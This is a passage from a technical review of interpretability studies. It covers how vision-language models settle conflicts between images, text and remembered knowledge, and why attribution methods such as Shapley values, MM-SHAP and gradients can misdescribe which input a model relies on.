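| Image | CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 24.8% |
| Caption | Pascal VOC | 86.0% | 92.3% | 55.0% | 96.3% |
| Caption | CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 90.5% | 99.3% |

The heads had similar effects on CIFAR-10, which is the fairer test because the team chose the heads using Pascal VOC. But on a set of bird photographs, the router head lowered accuracy on caption questions by 4.9 points. No single head raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images above 50%, even at ten times its normal strength, so most of the model's difficulty with those images must come from somewhere else.

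### The answer layer by layer

The logit lens applies the network's final output step to the activity at an earlier layer. This gives the probability the network would assign to each answer if it stopped at that layer.

Golovanevsky and colleagues used it on their recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry. For questions about "this" strawberry, the picture's color had a clear lead by the middle layers. For questions about "most" strawberries, the typical color rose in the middle to late layers, and the picture's color often overtook it near the end. They conclude that models start from stored knowledge and later override it with visual input.

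That describes LLaVA-Next better than the other two models. With the "most" question, the leading answer changed on 58% of LLaVA-Next's color items, but on only 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. On the few Janus-Pro items where it changed, it switched to the typical color more often than to the color in the picture.

To test whether these layers affect the answer, the team took the average difference in activity between the two questions and added it at the last position. Adding it in four layers, starting at layer 16, 17 or 18 depending on the model, switched 90 to 94% of color answers from the typical color to the one shown. Switching answers from the color shown to the typical one worked in 46 to 57% of cases. The team takes this to mean that overriding a prior is easier than restoring it. But they tested each direction on a different set of items that the model had originally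 got wrong, so the items may account for some of the difference.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters. The average point at which the shown color took a stable lead ranged from 36% of the way through the network in Janus-Pro to 71% in Qwen2-VL.

They then tested whether models that answer "yellow" for a blue banana had failed to register the blue. They measured how much the network's activity, partway through the network, differed between a blue banana and a yellow one. The difference was about as large when the model answered "yellow" for the blue banana as when it answered "blue", with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20 across models. Probes recovered the color with nearly equal confidence in both groups. This is good evidence that most of these errors don't come from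 a failure to register the color. It is weaker evidence that the color signal was equally strong in both groups, because a probe can identify blue reliably even when the rest of the network responds to it only weakly.

Their other two arguments add less evidence. The team reports that a model's success rate correlates with the gap between the two answers in the final layer (0.85), but the two measures are bound to be related because success is defined as the shown color leading in that layer. They also copied activity at all positions in a chosen layer from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one, which switched 60 to 84% of answers from the shown color to the typical one. As noted above, that patch should reproduce the yellow-banana run at any layer. The yellow also came from a picture of a yellow banana, so the switch doesn't show that prior knowledge overruled vision.

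Patching only the image's positions switched 51 to 84% of answers, while patching only the text's positions switched at most 2%. So at that layer, the answer still depended on information at the image's positions.

### Text that takes over late

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, applied the logit lens to photos with false descriptions. When LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) ended up following the text, the answer supported by the image was ahead on average in the early and middle layers but fell behind in the late ones. The team calls this "late-layer textual override".

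At the layer where the probabilities changed most abruptly, the change favored the text in 85% of failures and the image in 89% of successes. Much of this follows from the definition of a failure as an item on which the text is ahead at the end. The early lead for the image is more interesting, because it doesn't follow from the final answer.

The models may not have been able to read every photo. The team kept items that a model answered correctly five times when given a true description, but a model could pass that test by reading the description and ignoring the photo. Testing with the photo alone would have been a better filter.

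*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (2026) used CLEVR-CONFLICT, a dataset in which a statement contradicts an image. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image on 9.2% of items and Qwen2.5-VL on 80.7%. The logit lens showed that LLaVA's answer was settled in the middle of the network, while Qwen's switched sharply in the late layers.

Patching identified the bridge module, which converts the vision encoder's output into input for the language model, as the point where visual information enters. The image has to pass through this module, so the result is better evidence that the method works than evidence about conflict. The researchers also replaced the MLP output in the layers where each model's answer became fixed. This flipped the answer on 73.3% of the items where Qwen had followed the text, but on 23.4% of those where LLaVA had. They attribute the gap to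 architecture, with the decision concentrated in Qwen and spread out in LLaVA.

Another possibility is that the two sets of items differ. Qwen followed the text on at most a fifth of all items, and it may have only slightly favored the text on these, so that a small intervention could reverse its answer. LLaVA's set could include up to nine tenths of the items, among them many on which it strongly favored the text. Comparing items with similar log-odds would test this.

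The MLPs mattered only when the conflicting text was present, so the researchers describe them as amplifying a preference that the text has activated. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, by Ortu, Jin and colleagues, reports a similar split between components for pictures that defy common sense, with attention favoring the picture and MLPs reinforcing stored knowledge.

### Silencing the heads that favor memory

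In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used the recolored objects again and patched between two questions about the same picture, such as "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" They kept only the items on which a model answered both questions correctly, so one run ended in "blue" and the other in "red".

Patching at the last position traced most of the change to a band of 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76% of the way through the network. Only 2.5 to 4.8% of attention heads had a clear effect. When the team silenced the heads that promoted the requested answer, 68 to 96% of the "usually" answers switched to the color in the picture, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the "here" answers changed.

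Silencing heads gives more convincing evidence of overruling than a probe can, because it adds no information about the picture. The shown color must therefore have been available in the runs that ended in "red", and in this case the model was right to overrule it.

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that vision is the default and that prior knowledge must override it. But the two runs differed only in the question, so some of these heads may carry the word "usually" rather than the knowledge that strawberries are red. Without that word, a model would reasonably report the color it sees. The team acknowledges this problem and also ran a version that changed the picture and kept the question the same. Silencing the heads found that way changed 1.8 to 40.6% of the "here" answers, so in at least one model the visual answer also depends on a small set of heads.

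The heads seem to have two roles. A few late heads write the answer itself, with the shown color among their top 20 words on over 80% of items. Most of the others almost never have either color near the top, but silencing them as part of the group changes the answer, so they probably affect which information reaches the later heads.

### An outcome that depends on early layers

All of these tests mainly measure the last position. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, 2026) instead looked at the positions where the subject of a question appears. They gave models a passage with a false fact about a person, building or artwork, then asked about that subject either by name or with a photo. The models could identify every subject and knew the true fact about each one.

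When the text named a building, Gemma-3-12B answered with the country it had learned in training, rather than the one given in the passage, on 2% of items. When a photo showed the building instead, it did so on 83%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed a similar gap when asked who made an artwork, at 4% when the text named the work and 52% when an image showed it. There was little or no gap for some other facts, such as birth years.

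Earlier research had found that MLPs in the early and middle layers add remembered facts at the subject's position. Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from that position to the passage, which moved answers about named subjects strongly toward memory. When they repeated the test with the MLPs' outputs restored from an ordinary run, most of the shift disappeared. So the passage affects answers largely by changing what the MLPs add. When the subject was shown in a photo, blocking attention had little effect. The researchers infer that the network recognizes a pictured subject too late for the passage to suppress the remembered fact.

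The control with restored outputs makes the account of named subjects persuasive, but the account of photos has a gap. If the model recognizes a photo's subject late, it isn't clear how early MLPs could already be recalling facts about that subject. Removing early MLPs at the photo's positions did move Qwen and Gemma toward the passage's answer. But that could also happen if those MLPs help the network recognize the building, because a model that doesn't recognize a building can't recall which country it is in.

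### Do the studies agree?

| Study | Competing sources | Method | Where the effect appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraselli and colleagues | Passage and memory | Blocking attention, removing MLPs | Early to middle layers, at the subject |
| Hua and colleagues | Image and caption | Amplifying heads | Layers 11, 13 and 19 of 28 |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Image and memory | Logit lens, added activity | Middle to late layers |
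| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Image and memory | Logit lens | 36–71% of depth |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Image and memory | Patching | Bands starting at 52–76% of depth |
| *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* | Image and text | Logit lens, replacing MLPs | Middle in LLaVA, late in Qwen |
| Li and colleagues | Image and text | Logit lens | Late layers |

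Most of these studies place the choice in the middle or later layers, at least as it appears at the last position. The early result from Paraselli and colleagues is consistent with this, because information about a building has to form at the building's position before it can reach the last one, and an intervention anywhere along that path can change the answer. The crossover layer, where one answer overtakes the other, is not always the best place to intervene. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to make InternVL2 follow the picture more, a change at layer 3 raised accuracy by up to 3.8 points, while the same methods at the crossover layer raised it by at most 0.3.

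Some apparent disagreements come from the choice of layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that patching only the last position switched 0 to 1% of answers from the shown color to the typical one, and concluded that this standard method fails in VLMs. Lietzow and colleagues used the same method successfully in five VLMs by patching later layers. The near-zero result suggests that the answer was not yet fixed at the last position in the layer Nooralahzadeh's team patched.

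The studies also seem to disagree about which source comes first, but the order is weak evidence of which source is the default, because the eventual winner is always the last to take the lead. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that the picture overrides memory late, Lietzow and colleagues that memory overrides the picture late, and Li and colleagues that text overrides the picture late. With the "most" question, the picture's color usually won. Lietzow's team kept only items on which memory won when the question asked for it, and Li's team describes items on which the text won. Each study would therefore tend to find that its winner took the lead last.

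Studies still disagree about where in the network LLaVA-1.6 settles a conflict. On CLEVR-CONFLICT, it committed to an answer in the middle of the network, but in Li's study the text overtook the image late in the network. Differences in the items or in the definition of commitment could explain the disagreement, but nobody has run both analyses on the same items.

### Limits of the methods

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent answers in the same form as the final layer, which is only roughly true. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) lists the resulting errors among its limitations. A late crossover may therefore mean that the answer became readable late, even if the network had settled on it earlier.

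Interventions can also create activity that never occurs in normal use. Multiplying a head's output by ten is an extreme example, but setting it to zero can also be unusual if the head is normally active. Patching inserts activity from one real run into a different run, and the later layers may respond unpredictably to the mixture. Counting how often the answer becomes something other than "dog" or "cat" helps detect this.

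The opposite problem occurs when a part seems unimportant because another can replace it. Suppose two heads can each supply "dog", but the second does so only when the first is inactive. The model's answer depends on the pair, but silencing either head alone doesn't change it. Jiang's and Lietzow's teams silenced heads in groups, which reduces this problem if the backup heads are in the same group.

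Nearly all of these results describe the first word of a short answer. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) points out that a conflict can arise at any step of a long chain of reasoning. A model could then settle it in its written reasoning, long before the final answer, and a map of layers at the last position would not show this.

The methods also require access to a network's internal activity, so the studies use open-weight models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may work differently. For example, Gemma-3-12B showed a large gap between named and pictured buildings, but Gemma-3-27B gave the remembered country on about 3% of items in both cases.

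## Attribution methods compared with conflict tests

Conflict tests and activation patching both require a second version of the input, such as the same photo with a false caption. An attribution method starts from one ordinary input and divides the credit for the model's output among its parts. Adding up the credit within each channel gives a split such as "60% text, 40% image". This split doesn't show which channel the model would follow in a conflict, since both channels can get equal credit even if the model follows the image every time they disagree.

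### How the methods assign credit

A gradient measures how fast a model's output would change if one number in the input changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the number itself. If a model's score is 0.6t + 0.4v, where t represents the text and v the image, and both equal 1, the text gets a credit of 0.6 and the image 0.4. In a real network, many numbers represent each token or image patch, and researchers add up their credits. The method takes little compute, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes. When a model already assigns its answer a probability near 1, small changes barely affect the output, so even a decisive input can get almost no credit. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one.

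An attention map shows how much weight the model gives each token when it produces the answer. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) rejects attention as a measure of reliance because the weights don't show whether a token pushed the model toward its answer or away from it. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) also cites research showing that attention weights can change without affecting the prediction. Information from the image and the text mixes inside the network, so attention to the text isn't necessarily reliance on the text.

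Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated. Here the players are the channels and the payoff is the model's score for its answer. Let f(T, V) be the score with both text and image, f(T) and f(V) the scores with only one of them, and f(∅) the score with neither. The credit is

φ(text) = ½[f(T) − f(∅)] + ½[f(T, V) − f(V)]

φ(image) = ½[f(V) − f(∅)] + ½[f(T, V) − f(T)]

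In each line, the first bracket is what the channel adds on its own, and the second is what it adds when the other channel is already present. The two credits always sum to f(T, V) − f(∅).

A model usually can't run with an input missing, so testing it "without the image" means replacing the image with something else. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applies the formula to a model that predicts the survival of brain tumor patients from tissue images and gene activity. It replaces a missing input with that input's average over the dataset.

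MM-SHAP treats every text token and image patch as a separate player. It replaces missing words with a mask token and missing patches with black squares. An input with 40 tokens has about a trillion possible subsets, so the method samples 81 of them and estimates each token's credit from those. It then adds up the absolute values within each channel:

text share = Σ|φ| over text tokens / Σ|φ| over all tokens

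Because it uses absolute values, this measures activity rather than net influence. If two words get +0.3 and −0.3 and the only image patch gets +0.2, the text share is 0.6/0.8, or 75%, even though the words cancel out and the entire net effect comes from the image.

*Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) introduced a measure of the same name, calculated from accuracy over a whole test set. To score the image, the method pairs each question with the image from a randomly chosen item and records how much accuracy falls. If accuracy drops from 70% to 40%, the loss is 30 points, or 43% of the original accuracy. The percentage makes it easier to compare models with different accuracy. The score can be negative if a channel hurts accuracy more than it helps.

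These methods seemed to disagree about LXMERT, an early vision-language model, mostly because the results being compared came from two different tasks. On questions about photographs, Gat and colleagues' method gave LXMERT Perceptual Scores of 41.6 for text and 32.5 for images, which convert to a text share of 56%. Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that LXMERT relies more on images because they found an average text share of 41.9% using MM-SHAP, but the task was judging whether a caption fits a picture. On questions about photographs, MM-SHAP gave a text share of 51.5%.

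### Two models that attribution can misdescribe

Suppose each channel can support "yes" (+1), support "no" (−1) or provide no evidence (0). The model answers "yes" when its score is positive and "no" when negative. Both channels support "yes" on the input to be explained.

The first model adds the evidence, with a score of 0.6 × text + 0.4 × image. With 0 standing for a missing channel, f(T, V) = 1, f(T) = 0.6, f(V) = 0.4 and f(∅) = 0. The text's credit is

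½(0.6 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.4) = 0.6

and the image's is 0.4. This is an accurate description of the score. But if the text supports "yes" and the image "no", the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and if they trade places it is −0.2. The text wins every conflict, not 60% of them, just as texture always won for the classifier that gave it 3 points to shape's 2.

The second model uses the image whenever there is one and turns to the text only if the image is missing. Now f(T, V), f(T) and f(V) are all 1, and f(∅) is 0. The text's credit is

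½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5

and the image also gets 0.5. Yet in a conflict, the image always wins.

The arithmetic is correct, and either channel would be enough on its own. But a third model, which uses the text whenever there is any, has the same four scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. So does a model that answers only when the channels don't contradict each other. No attribution formula that uses only these four scores can distinguish these models, because none of the four inputs contains a conflict.

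Now explain the second model again, but replace a missing channel with one that supports "no" instead of one that provides no evidence. The score with both channels replaced is −1. Restoring the text alone leaves it at −1, since the image still supports "no", while restoring the image alone raises it to +1. The credits are

text: ½(−1 − (−1)) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

image: ½(1 − (−1)) + ½(1 − (−1)) = 2

All of the attribution goes to the image because two of the four inputs are now conflict trials. The table compares the methods on both models. The entries for gradient times input treat the evidence as continuous. The entries for shuffling assume a test set where the two channels always agree, half the time on "yes" and half on "no".

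| Method | Additive model | Image-first model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley, channel removed | 60% text, 40% image | 50% text, 50% image |
| Shapley, channel contradicted | 60% text, 40% image | 100% image |
| Gradient times input | 60% text, 40% image | 100% image |
| Accuracy lost when text is shuffled | 50 points | 0 points |
| Accuracy lost when image is shuffled | 0 points | 50 points |
| Winner of every conflict | Text | Image |

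Shuffling identifies the input the model follows in both cases because it creates conflicts between inputs. Half of the random replacements support the wrong answer, and the model gets those items wrong only if it follows the shuffled input. Amit and colleagues therefore group the Perceptual Score with tests that contradict an input, separately from tests that delete one.

However, this is an uncontrolled conflict test. A question about a kettle may be paired with a picture of a beach, which contradicts nothing. Replacements from items with the same correct answer affect the score in the opposite way to replacements from items with a different one, and *SHAPE* (2022) points out that these effects can cancel out in the average. As the chest X-ray study of misleading context showed, a loss of accuracy doesn't establish that the model adopted the replacement's answer.

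An attribution always compares the input with a reference, and the choice of reference determines what the attribution measures. Replacing a channel with a blank measures how much the model gains from having that channel, while replacing it with contrary evidence measures how far that evidence would shift the model's output. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that several Shapley-based methods can be decomposed into comparisons with individual reference inputs, and recommends choosing references that fit the question.

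Many papers instead justify Shapley values by citing a theorem that no other method satisfies certain reasonable axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that this uniqueness means little in practice, because researchers set up the game in different ways and get very different results. Some versions give credit to features that the model never uses. The same caution applies to Integrated Gradients. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), several sets of axioms are satisfied only by Integrated Gradients, but each set fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

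Some methods report the overlap between channels separately. With removal as the reference, the interaction in the image-first model is f(T, V) − f(T) − f(V) + f(∅) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The brain tumor study interprets a negative interaction as redundancy. That interpretation is correct for this model, and it helps show that the 50/50 split doesn't mean the model needs both channels. But the interaction doesn't show which channel the model would follow in a conflict, because it is also −1 in the text-first model.

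Amit and colleagues use information theory to measure overlap between channels. They divide the information about a model's output into information unique to one channel, information both channels provide, and information only their combination provides. A channel's score is its share of the unique information. When two channels always agree, neither provides unique information, so the score is undefined (0/0) in the case where researchers most want to know which channel the model uses. The score also hardly changes when the channels contradict each other. For four VLMs, the text's share differed by at most 1.6 points between normal captions and captions with a wrong word.

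### Testing the methods on known classifiers

Researchers can rarely check an attribution, because nobody knows how much a large model relies on each channel. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers whose reliance on each channel was known. Each input paired a picture of a handwritten digit with a text record containing an independently chosen number. One classifier learned to report the digit in the picture and the other to report the number in the text, so only one channel was useful to each. Their accuracy was 95% and 100%, respectively.

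The researchers applied several attribution methods to 100 inputs per classifier and counted a hit when a method gave the most credit to the right channel. Besides the methods above, they included KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, and EAGLE and MultiViz, two tools for inspecting multimodal models. InterSHAP, which the brain tumor study used, and the team's own Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) both treat each channel as a single player.

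| Method | Image's share, image classifier | Hits, image classifier | Image's share, text classifier | Hits, text classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 84% | 94% | 77% | 12% |
| KernelSHAP | 63% | 99.7% | 52% | 40% |
| MM-SHAP | 45% | 28% | 35% | 97% |
| EAGLE | 56% | 68% | 31% | 94% |
| MultiViz | 52% | 57% | 27% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| CMA | 88% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

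Gradient times input favored the image for both classifiers, and MM-SHAP favored the text for both, so each method's high hit rate on one classifier is mostly luck. Averaged over the two classifiers, gradient times input was right 53% of the time and MM-SHAP 62%, compared with 50% for always choosing the image.

Every method gave the image a larger share for the image classifier than for the text classifier, so the shares contain some information about how models differ. But the two classifiers rely on opposite channels, and their image shares differed by only 7 points under gradient times input and 10 under MM-SHAP. It is therefore risky to interpret MM-SHAP's shares as absolute amounts. Parcalabescu and Frank call CLIP balanced because its text share averaged 50.7%, but in this test MM-SHAP gave 55% to text that the image classifier had no reason to use.

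The absolute values may be part of the reason. Estimates from a small sample of subsets are noisy, so a long string of irrelevant words will get many small positive and negative credits. Summing their absolute values accumulates this noise instead of letting most of it cancel. Masking words can also change the output just because the masked input is unusual.

Parcalabescu and Frank present a similar result as a strength of MM-SHAP. LXMERT's accuracy on a counting task fell from 69% to 43% when the false captions used small numbers, which models tend to prefer, but its text share stayed at 46 to 47%. They conclude that MM-SHAP measures how much a model uses a channel, regardless of whether its answer is correct. That may be true, but a score that responds weakly to everything would also have barely changed.

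### Counterfactual references

CMA finds its references by searching for an edited image and an edited text that together change the classifier's prediction. Two diffusion models, which generate realistic images and text by gradually removing noise, produce the candidate edits. The search keeps edits that make the original prediction less likely and favors those close to the original input. It needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients or weights.

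Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray and its report "abnormal", but labels the pair "normal" after both are edited. CMA calculates the log-odds of "abnormal", f, for four inputs: the original pair, the original image with the edited report (V), the edited image with the original report (T), and the edited pair (now ∅). The image's effect is f(V) − f(∅), and the text's is f(T) − f(∅). CMA keeps the interaction as a separate term, whereas ordinary Shapley values would divide it equally between the image and the text.

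The two mixed inputs are close to conflict trials, but an edited report may not support "normal" on its own, because only the edited pair as a whole has to change the prediction. The search may even leave one channel unchanged. That channel is then the same in all four inputs, so its effect and the interaction are both zero by definition. CMA would then attribute the whole change to the other channel, even if editing the unchanged one could also have altered the prediction. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the attribution depends on how the search works, and that their search steers text edits more directly than image edits.

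*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) provides some theoretical support for such references in a related setting, Integrated Gradients on medical data. Under assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves, a reference closer to the true counterfactual has a lower upper bound on its error. But the paper measures error against the attribution that a perfect counterfactual would give, so the result is a reason to search carefully only if one has already decided to ask what would change the prediction.

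InterSHAP matched the perfect scores on the two classifiers without using counterfactuals, so those scores don't show that counterfactuals help. Treating a whole channel as one player may explain the results. These are also easy cases, since neither classifier could get any useful evidence from its second channel. The image-first model above is a harder case because both channels are informative.

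A second experiment gets closer to a real conflict. The team trained a classifier on chest X-rays and reports, with a hospital's mark on some of the abnormal images. When the mark later appeared on other images, the classifier followed it 97% of the time despite contrary evidence. CMA assigned the image 19% of the credit on inputs without the mark and 78% on inputs where the classifier had followed the mark. InterSHAP separated the two groups equally well, though each had at most ten inputs.

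Counterfactuals had a clearer advantage in finding the mark. The researchers measured the overlap between the area each method highlighted and the mark's true location, on a scale from 0 to 1. CMA scored 0.84, and the next best method scored 0.15. Researchers can also check the edit directly. In a similar experiment with digits, a small mark in the corner made the classifier classify a 7 as a 0. Removing the mark changed the answer to 7, while editing only the text left it at 0.

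CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU, so Hasić and colleagues recommend it for audits rather than live use. They also warn that an edit can change the prediction without being medically realistic. If the search finds no edit that changes the prediction, CMA returns the candidate that lowered the log-odds most and marks the result as unsuccessful.

The team also ran CMA on Qwen3.8 Omni Flash through a commercial interface, using 47 dermatology cases. The text's share rose from 30% for the shortest descriptions to 53% for the longest, while the image's share fell from 42% to 16%. Hasić and colleagues say CMA correctly quantified a shift toward text, but this test has no known answer to compare the result with. The model may well rely more on longer descriptions, but they also give the search more text to edit, which could increase the text's share even if the model's reliance stayed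 the same.

### Gradients when an agent follows the code

Zhang and colleagues measured gradient times input on items where a page's code contradicted the screenshot. If attribution showed which input the agent acted on, the screenshot should get much less credit when the agent followed the code than when it followed the screenshot. The table gives the average credit per image token.

| Model | Agent followed the code | Agent followed the screenshot |
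| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.024 | 0.023 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows a modest difference in the expected direction, and the other two models show a slight difference in the opposite direction. A reader could not tell from these numbers alone which channel the answer came from.

Zhang and colleagues cite these values as evidence that the models overrode what they saw, and note that the image's credit was above zero on every item where the code won. Credit above zero is weak evidence, because almost any change to the image tokens of a working network will affect its output a little. The values also don't show that the models had extracted the right word from the screenshot, since the page's layout or colors can also produce a large gradient.

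The team also compared the credit given to the two channels directly, and rightly dropped the result. Image tokens and text tokens enter the network as numbers on different scales, so one version of the comparison gave about 99% of the credit to the code almost regardless of what the model answered. Another version had a correlation of at most about 0.05 with the model's choices. The difference in scale may also explain why gradient times input gave more credit to the image for both of Hasić's classifiers. By contrast, removing the conflicting word from the code changed most of the answers in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had followed the code.

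### Where attribution has the advantage

A following rate describes a model's behavior over a set of items, while an attribution can describe one ordinary input. A doctor who wants to know why a system gave a particular patient a diagnosis gets little help from a following rate on other patients. Someone could make a conflict for this patient, but they would have to guess what the model used to decide what to contradict.

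Attribution can help with that guess because it assigns credit to individual parts of a channel. In one of Parcalabescu and Frank's examples, the picture shows a phone and a false caption says "keyboard". The word "keyboard" correctly made one model less confident that the caption fits the picture, but it made CLIP and LXMERT more confident. An ordinary conflict test would show only whether each model accepted the caption. However, the locations that attribution identifies aren't always reliable. On the marked X-rays, gradient times input scored 0.00 for overlap and MM-SHAP scored 0.08.

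Some tasks also have no sensible conflict version. If the task is to judge whether a caption fits a picture, a contradictory caption makes "no" the right answer, and that answer doesn't show which input the model followed. Measuring how much accuracy drops when an input is removed fails here too. A model that compares a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat will correctly reject the pair, and it will probably also reject the caption when the picture is missing. Its accuracy then stays the same, so the picture appears unimportant even though the model used it. Parcalabescu and Frank developed MM-SHAP, which uses the model's score instead of its accuracy, partly for such cases.

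The two approaches work well together. Attribution on an ordinary input can suggest that a model depends on a watermark, and removing the watermark or adding it to a contrary example can test whether it does.

### What can be proved about attributions

The image-first and text-first models have the same attributions but behave differently. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general for methods with two common properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the reference. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

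Two models with a single input x show how this can go wrong. The input to explain is x = 1 and the reference is x = 0. The first model is f(x) = x. The second model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires both models to give x a credit of f(1) − f(0) = 1, but increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The credit compares the output at x = 1 with the output at a distant reference, so it doesn't show how the output responds to small changes near x = 1.

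The theorem covers any two ways that a model might behave near an input, such as rising or falling. Suppose a user tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone. Let the sensitivity be the worst-case probability of recognizing one behavior and the specificity the worst-case probability of recognizing the other. For a complete and linear method,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also achieves 1. The result requires a class of models flexible enough to have either behavior near a given input and adjust elsewhere. Neural networks meet this requirement. The result also applies to groups of features, such as all the pixels in an image.

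This is a worst-case result, so real networks could be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing. The image test was demanding because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel rarely matters much.

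The theorem assumes that the reference lies outside the range of inputs the user is asking about, so it doesn't rule out every use of a reference. When the reference is a contradictory channel, the user is asking what the model does at the reference itself, and the calculation includes that input. The four scores are then the most informative result, because averaging them into two credits can hide which mixed input changed the answer.

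One response to the theorem is to drop one of its conditions. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) keep linearity but argue that completeness is too restrictive. They prove that if a method satisfies completeness, linearity and a third common property, that features with no effect get no credit, it can differ from a form of gradient times input only by an amount that depends on the model's curvature. Such methods may therefore share the faults of gradient times input.

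They build attributions from simple pieces instead, and one version averages the model's output over all values of the other features. For the image-first model, if the three values of each channel are equally likely, the average is (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3 for the text and 1 for the image. The text's share is therefore 25% and the image's is 75%. This is a third result for the same model because the method uses a third reference, a mixture of agreement, absence and conflict.

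*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores that are neither complete nor linear. Only the differences between its scores matter, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this method, but only tests on models with known behavior can show that its scores are reliable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different theorem. When features are strongly correlated, as a page's screenshot and code are, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable, because equally good models can rely on different features. Two robot policies in the LIBERO-Object tests, for example, both did well on ordinary tasks, but one ignored the instruction and the other partly followed it. A ranking faithful to each policy would have to change between them, so it would not be stable. This limits what anyone can infer about a dataset or training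 method from a single model's attribution or conflict results.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it. They calculate that a brute-force test would need about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output from 5% changes to ten pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, even if the model is known to change smoothly. A conflict trial tests the input of interest directly in one run because the experimenter has already chosen it, but it gives no information about inputs the experimenter didn't think to try.
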